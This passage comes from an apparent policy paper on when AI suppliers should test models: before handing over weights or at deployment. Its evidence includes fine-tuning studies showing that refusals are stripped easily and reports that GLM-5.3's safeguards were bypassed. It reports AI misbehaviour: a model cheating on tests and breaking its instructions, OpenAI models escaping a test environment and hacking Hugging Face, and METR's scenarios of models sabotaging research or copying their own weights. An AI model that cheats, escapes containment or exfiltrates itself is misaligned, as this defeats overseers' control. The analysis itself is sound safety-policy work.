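A supplier can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that a recipient has none to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. The filtered models did much worse on the biology that the researchers used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, but about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

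The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text). The filtered models largely resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps. The researchers also retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, much as a customer might adapt a model to its own documents. This harmless training quickly undid one of the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

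As O'Brien and colleagues concede, 10,000 steps is not very many, and a recipient who can run 100 can cheaply run more. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the knowledge in another way. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, as the unfiltered one did. A recipient that connects a model to a search engine or its own library does much the same thing. The model may not add much if a person could easily find the material without help, but a private library of unpublished research is more worrying.

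Combining the filter with an added safeguard stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no such combination worked when the models were both trained further and given the abstracts. A supplier that tests further training and added documents only separately could therefore pass a model that fails when a recipient combines them.

The models in this study were much weaker than commercial ones, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project. Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language. A weak filter may achieve nothing. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology sources and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. A supplier's statement that it filtered the training data is therefore not worth much without test results.

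### Whether safeguards survive modification

Most developers rely on refusals, which take less work to add than a new training run but are much easier to lose. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences against tampering. They applied nine kinds of modification, some malicious and some harmless in intent, and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the models complied.

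All 21 models, including the five with extra defences, had a worst score above 0.74. The researchers counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some models complied with everything but had lost much of the ability that would have made their help dangerous.

These scores measure how readily a model complies more than how dangerous it is, since a small model may comply but give useless advice. The models were also far smaller than the best ones of 2026, and a larger model might conceivably keep its refusals better. Still, a supplier that wants to count refusals as a safeguard after delivering weights would need good evidence that its model is an exception.

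Evidence that a defence withstands hostile training should preferably come from someone other than the people who built it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of research on such defences, in which the builders often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the people who built the defence, though they attacked it harder than earlier researchers had attacked their own.

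Recipients who mean no harm also weaken safeguards, though usually by less. *SafeGene* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers adapted models from five families to ordinary tasks. The adaptation raised the average success rate of attacks on the models from about 32% to about 40%. An add-on that the researchers designed to restore safety lowered the rate to 28%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the tasks. A careful recipient who knew about the damage could therefore repair some of it.

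The eight-point rise is small, and the starting figure of 32% is arguably more worrying. *GradShield* (2026) notes that seemingly minor choices in how researchers run a safety test can greatly change the result, so a difference this small needs some caution.

People also modify models that have already been modified. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that by March 2026 there were over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse these derivatives without repeating the original safety training. A company might download a version that a stranger adapted for customer service and assume that Alibaba's test results still applied to it, even though Alibaba ran its tests before that version existed.

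### What governments found in downloaded models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments can check the developer's claims without its cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tested safeguards for Anthropic, has done this with several Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran the model on its own cloud servers.

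Z.ai had published results for coding but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tested all of these. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

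The most useful finding was that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, with no malicious purpose stated. A supplier that tested only the malicious requests would have reported fairly good safeguards, even though a recipient who used the model as an agent would have found none.

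CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals before testing it, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. In this respect, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release was more demanding than the government's test of GLM-5.2 after release.

CAISI's results have also differed from developers' claims about general ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that the model could not have seen in training. In April 2026, CAISI judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, so its comparisons deserve some scepticism too.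 But developers have an obvious incentive to publish flattering coding scores and leave out how well their models can hack.

Some disagreements between test results come from the set-up, not from anyone's motives. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also warns that the same model might behave differently on another company's servers, especially in tests of security and safeguards. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A supplier that tests a model in one language shouldn't assume that it will behave the same way for a customer who works in another.

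CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights were released, too late for anyone to withhold them. Evaluators could test Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 earlier, because the company launched it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, came out on July 23. It covered only hacking, and the institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model.

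One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would be a harder target. Even so, Moonshot AI could have read these results four days before its deadline for releasing the weights.

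Z.ai set a similar interval for its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model in August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This time it also published a hacking test, and the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, gives the test's settings.

The extra two weeks do not seem to have helped much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that in September, researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a hosted model with filters has an obvious advantage in such a comparison. Pogorelec (2026)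 described later tests by the security company Irregular in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

A duty to test before transfer would not by itself have changed this outcome, because Z.ai did test the model, knew it was good at hacking, and released the weights anyway.

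### Matching the test to the hand-over

A supplier should count a safeguard in its test results only if it will still be working when the recipient uses the model and the recipient can't remove it. A supplier of hosted access should test the service as customers will get it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring, and attack those safeguards as hard as possible. A supplier that delivers the weights should assume the safeguards are gone and measure what the model can do without them.

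| Form of hand-over | Version to test | Safeguards to count | What else to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The service as shipped, and the model without refusals | All those the supplier will run | The tools that the service offers |
| Hosted access with fine-tuning | Copies retrained through the service, on harmless and harmful data | Filters, monitoring and checks on training data | How far refusals weaken |
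| Resale through a partner that only hosts | The model as the partner will serve it | Those the partner has agreed to run | Differences from the supplier's own service |
| Managed private cloud that the operator can't monitor | The service with monitoring off | Refusals and filters | Repeated attempts that nobody would notice |
| Sealed machine | The exact machine as delivered | Refusals and filters inside it | Unlimited attempts, with no later repairs |
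| Weights delivered to a known recipient | The model without refusals, retrained as well as the recipient or a likely thief could manage | None, though filtered training data may lower the capability results | The recipient's planned tools and data, together with retraining |
| Open-weight release | The model without refusals, retrained as well as anyone plausibly could | The same as for delivered weights | Common tools, and a comparison with published models |

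An affiliate with its own copy of a model, or a buyer of all the rights to it, is a known recipient like any other. A custom or distilled version of the model needs its own test.

Suppliers need to test hosted models with refusals removed as well, because filters sometimes fail and models are sometimes stolen. A supplier can't say how strong its safeguards have to be until it knows how much harm the model could do without them.

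A recipient who gets a model on a sealed machine can't retrain it, so its refusals still offer some protection, but nobody will close the recipient's account after repeated suspicious requests. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker who made that many attempts against a live target would probably be noticed, but one working in private could let the machine run. A test that allows ten attempts therefore shows little about what a recipient with unlimited time could do.

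A supplier has reason to test a model as if the customer planned to make a pathogen, even when the customer is a respectable bank. The bank's copy may end up elsewhere, and its engineers may weaken the refusals by accident. Such testing may seem insulting, or at least wasteful, when the supplier could consider only the "normal or expected use", as weapons reviewers do. The supplier may still decide to trust the bank with a dangerous model, but it should know how dangerous the model is when it decides. Ordinary tests of refusals are also useful, since most of the bank's staff will use the model more or less as it arrived.

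Cost is a more serious objection, because few suppliers have OpenAI's training methods or can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. They could first run a cheaper test on a version that has good tools and doesn't refuse requests. If that version scores far below both the danger threshold and the best published models, more retraining probably won't change the decision. If it comes close, the supplier has a good reason to pay for the full test or withhold the weights.

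The worst-case test also becomes less informative as models improve. If a developer's hosted model has already reached Critical for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's Astra has, the developer hardly needs an expensive experiment to learn that the same weights would be dangerous without safeguards. The test can still show how much more a recipient could do with such a model than with those it can already download, but the decision whether to transfer the model will depend mostly on who the recipient is.

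### What no supplier test can settle

Even a worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same weights. A supplier can reduce the problem by leaving a wide margin below the danger threshold, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be for a copy that may run for ten years.

Suppliers also can't foresee everything recipients will build. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) think that original developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification, while those who modify a model may know too little about it to find the risks. They note that a legitimate improvement can be dangerous too. For example, a hospital may have a good reason to train a model to be better at virology, but everyone with access to the model can then use that improved ability.

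Testing a model cannot reveal facts about the recipient, such as whether its staff check the answers, whether its records are up to date (the military's apparently were not at Minab), and whether it will still have the same owners and intentions in three years. Most tests of dangerous abilities also use harmless stand-ins, so even a perfect score on questions about laboratory work leaves some doubt about what would happen in a laboratory.

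In the Malaysian company's case, a good test before delivery could have shown that the model was able to break into a weakly defended network, but not how well the company's customers defended their own networks.

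## The arguments for transfer, deployment and earlier triggers

Other things being equal, a test at deployment would usually be better than one before delivery, because it can also find dangers that come from the recipient's tools, records and staff. The reason to test earlier is that a supplier may be unable to act on a danger it discovers after handing over the weights.

### The argument for testing before transfer

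The argument runs as follows:

1. Once a supplier has handed over a model, it may never regain the power to stop the harm the model does.
2. The supplier knows the model better than the recipient does and can test it more cheaply.
3. If the duty to test falls due only at deployment, a model can go into use without anybody having tested it.
4. The supplier should therefore have to finish its safety evaluation before the transfer.

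Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, although each of its premises has defenders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, comes closest. It compares dangerous capabilities to software security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has had time to fix them. It suggests that developers might likewise hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they can show that safe deployment is feasible. But this suggestion concerns publishing the weights, not selling them to one customer.

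The three premises establish the conclusion only if a test before transfer finds a useful share of the dangers and the supplier or a regulator acts on a bad result.

### Can the supplier keep control?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, describes an American company that learned its product was dangerous only after selling it. In 1937, S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze. When doctors reported deaths, the Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. More than 100 people had died by the time they finished. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling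 it.

Model weights would be harder to recall than medicine. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, its new language model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in violation of Meta's terms. Meta had intended to transfer the weights privately, but the result was close to an open-weight release.

One objection to the first premise is that suppliers can choose to keep control. Under one of OpenAI's agreements with the US government, the model reportedly runs only on cloud machines managed by OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI controls monitoring, updates and incident response. AI CERTs, a certification company, adds that supporters of the arrangement think real-time repairs would be impossible on the customer's own hardware. If a supplier can serve even a government this way, a rule to address lost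 control may seem unnecessary.

But a supplier that keeps this much control hasn't transferred the model, so the premise doesn't apply to it. The objection shows that suppliers can often choose between transferring a model and hosting it. A transfer trigger would encourage hosting, because a supplier that could still shut the model off could leave some of its testing until later. That incentive seems useful, though nobody appears to have defended the trigger on this ground. It won't persuade every customer to accept hosted access, because the Pentagon has treated a supplier's continuing control as a security risk in itself.

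Some proposed laws also rely on a company's ability to shut down its model. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company could be sure of complying only if it still hosted the model.

A better objection is that losing control of a model matters little when the recipient could download an equally capable one elsewhere. This is true of many models, and perhaps of most that companies license to one another. However, a supplier has to test its model to know whether this is true of its own.

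### Does the supplier know the model best?

The second premise partly concerns how many parties would have to evaluate a model. Anderljung and colleagues point out that training an advanced model costs tens of millions of dollars (a 2023 figure) while running one costs far less, so far more people can use a dangerous model than can make one. If a developer sells a model's weights to 40 hospitals, one good evaluation can serve them all. If each hospital has to evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities, there will be 40 evaluations, mostly by people who have never done one.

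People who favour regulating models make a similar argument about regulation in general. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises it, putting the burden of compliance on developers leaves users free to deploy AI as they see fit, which should help the technology spread in the long run.

Some recipients know more than their supplier about a particular risk, as Los Alamos does about nuclear weapons. This is a reason for the supplier not to test alone, but it doesn't count against testing early. Scientists from Los Alamos could have run their part of the evaluation on OpenAI's machines, or on a temporary copy at the laboratory, before OpenAI delivered o3 for general use.

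A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows a model well until many people have used it. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what it can do. Users found that language models solve problems much better when asked to reason step by step. One user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI first deployed it. The supplier may know more about a model than the recipient does, but a year of public use may reveal things that neither of them knew.

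This weakens the case for relying on a single test before a first transfer. But it gives little support to attaching the duty to the recipient's deployment instead, because a bank with 300 employees won't discover what a million users would. It seems to support a period of hosted use before the supplier gives anyone the weights. OpenAI followed that order with o3, as did Moonshot AI with Kimi K3, and both would have learned of any surprises from the first few weeks while they could still withhold the weights. No published proposal seems to require this for private transfers. Such a requirement would be awkward for a model built for a single secret customer, who might be the only user it ever has.

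### Would a model really go untested?

Lawyers may find the third premise out of date, since the American state laws and the EU's AI Act already apply when a developer supplies a new model to a single customer. For the first hand-over of a new model, the dispute between "transfer" and "deployment" is largely about terminology, because a deployment trigger in California's sense already covers that transfer.

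A narrower version of the premise still holds, because the state laws have gaps for models already online and for buyers that have never trained a model. METR also notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but the company can violate only commitments it chose to make.

These laws may also not last. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Congress could therefore replace the broad definitions of "deploy" with narrower ones, perhaps without considering private sales.

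The same draft would put a duty of care on AI companies, which might suit transfers well because such a duty does not depend on a particular event. A supplier that delivered an untested model to a careless customer could breach it whether the law called the delivery a transfer, a deployment or something else. But courts usually apply such duties after the harm, so a company would have to guess in advance how much testing was reasonable.

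A legal requirement to test models before release can also let untested models through. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed. This may be tolerable for a hosted model, since the developer could still add safeguards if the results came a month late. For delivered weights, late results would be little more than a warning, so a rule for transfers should probably not let the developer proceed just because the evaluator missed its deadline.

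### The case for waiting until deployment

Supporters of a later trigger say that one can learn little about safety from the model alone. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of models. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

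Even people who want early tests accept much of this. Anderljung and colleagues write that whether a model's action is harmful "may depend almost entirely on context" that the developer can't see. A model that writes good promotional text is useful to both a company's communications staff and a propagandist.

Engineers in other fields normally test a system in the conditions where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of a self-driving car, for which the conditions include the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Safety work on the most capable language models has mostly been "upstream", which means testing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. By the standard of other fields, a developer that tests only upstream has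 left out most of what a safety engineer would ordinarily do.

OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. After a new model that could work for long periods caused several incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and built new tests from the failures. Better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when it reflects what the model will do in deployment, including how long it will work at a time. But OpenAI could see the failures and pause the model only because the model was on its own computers.

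The British government has favoured what Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, called a "context-based approach", in which regulators who understand each sector deal with AI systems "at the point of use". Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks this works well for some issues but wants Britain to add compulsory testing of the most powerful models before deployment.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket statement excluding either is unhelpful. This seems right. Whether a model gives good advice about a hospital's patients depends on the hospital, but a supplier doesn't need to know who the customer is to test whether the model's weights contain detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen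 more infectious.

The comparison with computers is also weaker than it looks. Nobody tests a laptop for misuse before selling it, but the US government restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips because of what some buyers would do with them. A very capable model is arguably more like those chips than like a laptop.

Another weakness of a duty at deployment is that it works best on the people who least need it. A hospital will run the tests the law requires, but a criminal who has obtained the weights will not evaluate them for cyber risk before an attack. Anderljung and colleagues make this point against sector-specific rules, which reach identifiable companies but miss criminals and hostile governments.

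Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still gives a strong reason to test systems at deployment, and the Minab strike illustrates what a test of the model alone can miss. But the argument gives a much weaker reason to skip testing the model before the supplier loses control of it.

### Wasted tests, small suppliers and open research

Some early tests will waste money, because the recipient may shelve the model, retrain it until the results no longer apply, or replace it with a newer one before launching anything. A recipient with a broad licence like Microsoft's could receive many models and launch only a few.

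The amount of waste would depend on how much of the evaluation is specific to one customer. A developer can measure once what its weights can do without refusals, and use the result for every delivery of the same version. The waste is greatest when a developer builds a model for a single customer who then loses interest, but the developer could reasonably include the cost of the tests in the price.

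Small suppliers have a stronger complaint. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create such tools. Howard would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and leave development alone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reports similar criticisms, including that controls on models hold back science and competition while preventing little harm. Its authors find many of these criticisms compelling but don't try to settle the debate.

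Open research would suffer most from a duty that attached to every licence. When a university group publishes a small model, everyone who downloads it receives a licence, and many will publish modified versions under further licences. If each of these needed a full safety evaluation, the group would stop publishing. Anderljung and colleagues want strict rules for the most dangerous models, but they call open release an important public good. It makes good models cheaper and lets academics study larger ones than they could otherwise afford, which helps the public hold developers to account. They also want governments to minimise the burden on developers with fewer resources, and suggest subsidies to help them comply.

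The cost objection is a good reason to limit a transfer duty to models that might be unusually dangerous, and to let one evaluation cover repeated deliveries, but moving the whole duty to deployment would only change who pays. The Carnegie Endowment warns that rules about use can be as onerous as rules about models, and often much more so, as with the EU's AI Act and several state bills. Rules about use can also hurt developers indirectly, since customers who face high compliance costs may not adopt the technology. The 40 hospitals might well prefer a supplier that had done the tests for them.

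OpenAI says it wants such a limit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks Congress on the company's behalf for compulsory safety rules that cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not start-ups or researchers. Lehane also warns against safety rules that become "open-weights policy by another name", and says open models are useful where customers need to run a model locally for security or sovereignty. Those customers include the ones who most often want a private transfer.

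OpenAI's interests are relevant here. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and hints that the measures OpenAI lists are easy for a wealthy firm to meet. A rule that exempts start-ups could still burden one that quickly outgrows the exemption without having built a testing team.

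Any legal threshold will miss some dangerous models. An article in Tech Policy Press objects to laws that measure risk by computing power, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, or more. This seems tolerable for rules on transfer, since a small model that wrongly denies people benefits does its harm in use, where rules about applications can deal with it. A small model that specialises in something dangerous, such as designing toxins, is a worrying exception, because a threshold based on computing power would miss it and a recipient could use it without deploying anything a regulator would notice.

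### The case for triggers before transfer

Others think even a duty at transfer would come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model for their own purposes, or the model may pursue aims nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Testing before launch makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk is to the customer, but testing a model just before launch prevents none of these harms if the company has already been using it for months.

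According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers of the most advanced models first deploy them internally for weeks or months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Pistillo adds that a company might keep a model to itself permanently, and that whether the EU's AI Act covers such use is still an open question.

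The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe employees using "helpful-only" versions, sometimes with permission to change the company's code or start new training runs. Ordinary customers have neither these versions nor these permissions. Because the company doesn't have to settle on a version for a launch, staff can keep retraining the model and connecting it to other systems, so a single assessment quickly goes out of date.

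METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, try to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and secure the weights before training anything more powerful. It still considers testing before deployment "likely a necessary measure", but not sufficient.

The idea of several stages predates METR's essay. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered two kinds of government licence, one to deploy a frontier model widely and one to develop it. They compared the deployment licence to the approval of a new drug. They worried that this licence alone would be inadequate because thieves can steal a model before launch, developers already use unreleased models in small trials, and a developer might use a model to invent things without ever launching it. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and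 warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

One of their precedents fits transfers unusually well. The US Federal Select Agent Program covers certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and most people who possess, use *or transfer* one must register with the government, follow rules for handling it and submit to inspections. Any of the three activities triggers these duties, because each can lead to a disaster. However, officials already know that the listed substances are dangerous, whereas somebody first has to find out whether a new model is.

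California nearly adopted duties at several stages. Under SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a developer would have needed a safety protocol before starting to train a frontier model, and a risk assessment and safeguards before releasing it. The bill would also have banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By contrast, Kwon and Casper find that a federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, provides no way to enforce its requirements until a company releases its model. This is odd because the bill covers scheming and loss of control, which could well begin inside the company before release.

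METR's worry became more concrete in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that no disclosure rule applied. OpenAI then asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also introduced what Lehane calls a mandatory gate for its Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI deployed it more broadly within the company.

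The incident supports early precautions, but it is an awkward argument for earlier testing, because the models broke out while OpenAI was testing them. An earlier duty to evaluate would have created the same danger sooner. Better isolation and monitoring during the test would have helped, and any rule that requires evaluation should require them too.

The proposals with the earliest triggers would apply before there is a model to test. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies state in advance what capabilities they expect, what risk thresholds they predict and which teams will carry out the evaluations, so that others can later check whether they kept their word. *Certified Safe* would have a regulator authorise each very large training run. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on what the finished model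 must demonstrate, and the developer would then run the experiments. Among other difficulties, the paper acknowledges that a company might quietly use a model without permission and that the process might slow American developers.

These earlier triggers would make a duty at transfer easier to meet, because a developer that has tested a model before letting its own engineers rely on it already has most of the capability results that a transfer would require. The earlier triggers would also cover research models that a licensee has rights to but the developer never means to launch.

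But they can't replace a duty at transfer. A developer that builds a model to order might deliver it without relying on it internally, so a trigger based on internal use would never apply. And a model that is safe enough when used by a few hundred of the developer's own staff, with monitoring and an off switch, may not be safe enough in a building that the developer can't enter. METR doesn't discuss private transfers, but it notes in a footnote that a developer can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping the use, whereas the risk of theft lasts as long as somebody holds the weights. This matters for private transfers because each one adds another holder from whom the weights could be stolen.

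### An illustration with invented numbers

The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the choice between transfer and deployment depends on control. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

Let d1 be the chance that a test before transfer finds a given danger, and d2 the chance that a test at deployment finds it. Let r be the share of the harm that somebody can still prevent after the transfer. Suppose that the two tests cost the same, that there is money for only one, and that a danger found before transfer does no harm at all. If the danger would otherwise cause 100 units of harm, the early test prevents 100 × d1 on average and the late test prevents 100 × r × d2. Testing before transfer is therefore better when

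d1 > r × d2.

Suppose d1 = 0.5 and d2 = 0.8, so the later test is much better at finding the danger. r might be 0.9 with hosted access, where the supplier can add a filter or close an account, and 0.1 with weights on the customer's own machines. Hosted access involves no transfer, so the early test in that case is one the supplier finishes before the customer gets access.

| | Hosted access (r = 0.9) | Delivered weights (r = 0.1) |
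|---|---|---|
| Harm that the early test prevents | 50 | 50 |
| Harm that the test at deployment prevents | 72 | 8 |
| Better single test | At deployment | Before transfer |

The two tests are equally good when r = 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. Below that value, the earlier test prevents more harm, even though it is the worse test, because it comes in time. This answers the strongest argument for a deployment trigger, that later tests are more realistic, because a much more realistic test can still prevent less harm.

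The calculation assumes that somebody performs the later test, which the third premise gives reason to doubt. If the recipient does so only half the time, the later test for hosted access prevents 36 units instead of 72, and the early test is better there too. With these numbers, the early test is better for hosted access once recipients skip the later one more than about 30% of the time.

A law could also require both tests. If the tests miss dangers independently, so that the later one is no less likely to find a danger because the earlier one missed it, doing both would prevent 86 units with hosted access and 54 with delivered weights. The second test accounts for 36 of those units with hosted access but only 4 with delivered weights. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a danger that one test misses is likely to be hard for the other to find too.

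Testing costs would rarely be equal either. If only one delivery in four led to deployment, testing at deployment would require a quarter as many tests as testing at transfer. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which may lead a supplier to withhold a harmless model from a hospital that needs it. It omits harm before the transfer as well. If thieves had already copied the weights, or employees had already misused the model, the test at transfer would prevent less than 50 units of harm. METR argues for testing even earlier for this reason.

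Using a single value of r is probably the most misleading simplification. How much harm can still be prevented depends on where the weights are, who would have to act, and whether they would want to. A bank that finds its own copy of a model wrongly accusing customers of fraud has a strong reason to switch it off, so r is high for that danger even though the supplier has no control. If a bank employee sells a copy to a criminal gang, r is close to zero. The test for false accusations can therefore wait until the bank has connected the model to its records, but the test for what a gang could do with the model can't wait that long, even though the weights and the customer are the same in both cases.

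## Dividing evaluation between supplier and recipient

The bank has the records needed to test for false accusations of fraud. The supplier usually has the version of the model without refusals and the skilled attackers needed to test what a criminal gang could do. It seems natural for each to run the test it is equipped for, but a law could also give both tests to one party, or move the whole duty to whoever owns the model.

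### Four allocations

| Allocation | Who pays | Who has the information | How a gap arises | How duplication arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone | The supplier, which can raise its price | The supplier knows the model but not the recipient's records, tools or staff | The recipient changes the model or its use after delivery | The supplier tests systems that careful customers test anyway |
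| Recipient alone | Every recipient | The recipient knows the use but seldom how the supplier trained the model | The recipient doesn't know how to test, or never deploys the model | Every recipient repeats the same capability tests |
| Responsibility passes with ownership | The seller until the sale, then the buyer | The buyer has only what the seller gives it | A licence passes control without ownership, or the buyer can't test | The buyer repeats tests because it can't rely on the seller's |
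| Both, each testing what it can observe | Each pays for its own tests | Each has a part and must share it | Each expects the other to run a test that needs both | Both run the same test, sometimes on purpose |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a full evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities costs $2 million and a test inside one hospital costs $100,000. If 40 hospitals buy the weights and each must run both, they spend a total of $84 million. If the supplier runs the capability evaluation once and each hospital tests only its own system, the total is $6 million.

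A supplier with sole responsibility could also do the evaluation for $6 million, but only if 40 hospitals let its staff see their patients' records and told it about every later change to the model. It would still be responsible for changes it couldn't prevent. Williams and colleagues worry that rules of this kind would lead suppliers to forbid modifications, which would deprive the hospitals of much of the benefit of having the weights.

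If the recipient alone is responsible for evaluation, the supplier can transfer the weights before anyone has to test them, and the hospitals may never learn about faults the supplier already knew about. Suppliers will probably still prefer this arrangement and try to write it into their contracts wherever the law allows.

If responsibility passes with ownership, as it would have under New York's dropped clause, everyone knows the date it changes hands. A buyer about to become responsible also has a reason to demand evidence before it pays. But as with that clause, the new owner may be unable to test the model, and a licensee with full control of it would have no evaluation duties because it isn't the owner.

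Sharing the work seems the best of the four options. Hacker and Holweg set out one version in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. The supplier tests the original model on standard benchmarks, and whoever adapts the model tests the new version in the setting where people will use it. Someone also runs the same tests on both versions and compares the results. This duplication is deliberate, because it shows who caused a fault. Suppose a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance discriminates against some of them. If the original model does the same, the supplier is responsible. If only the adapted version does it, the problem must be in the adapter's data.

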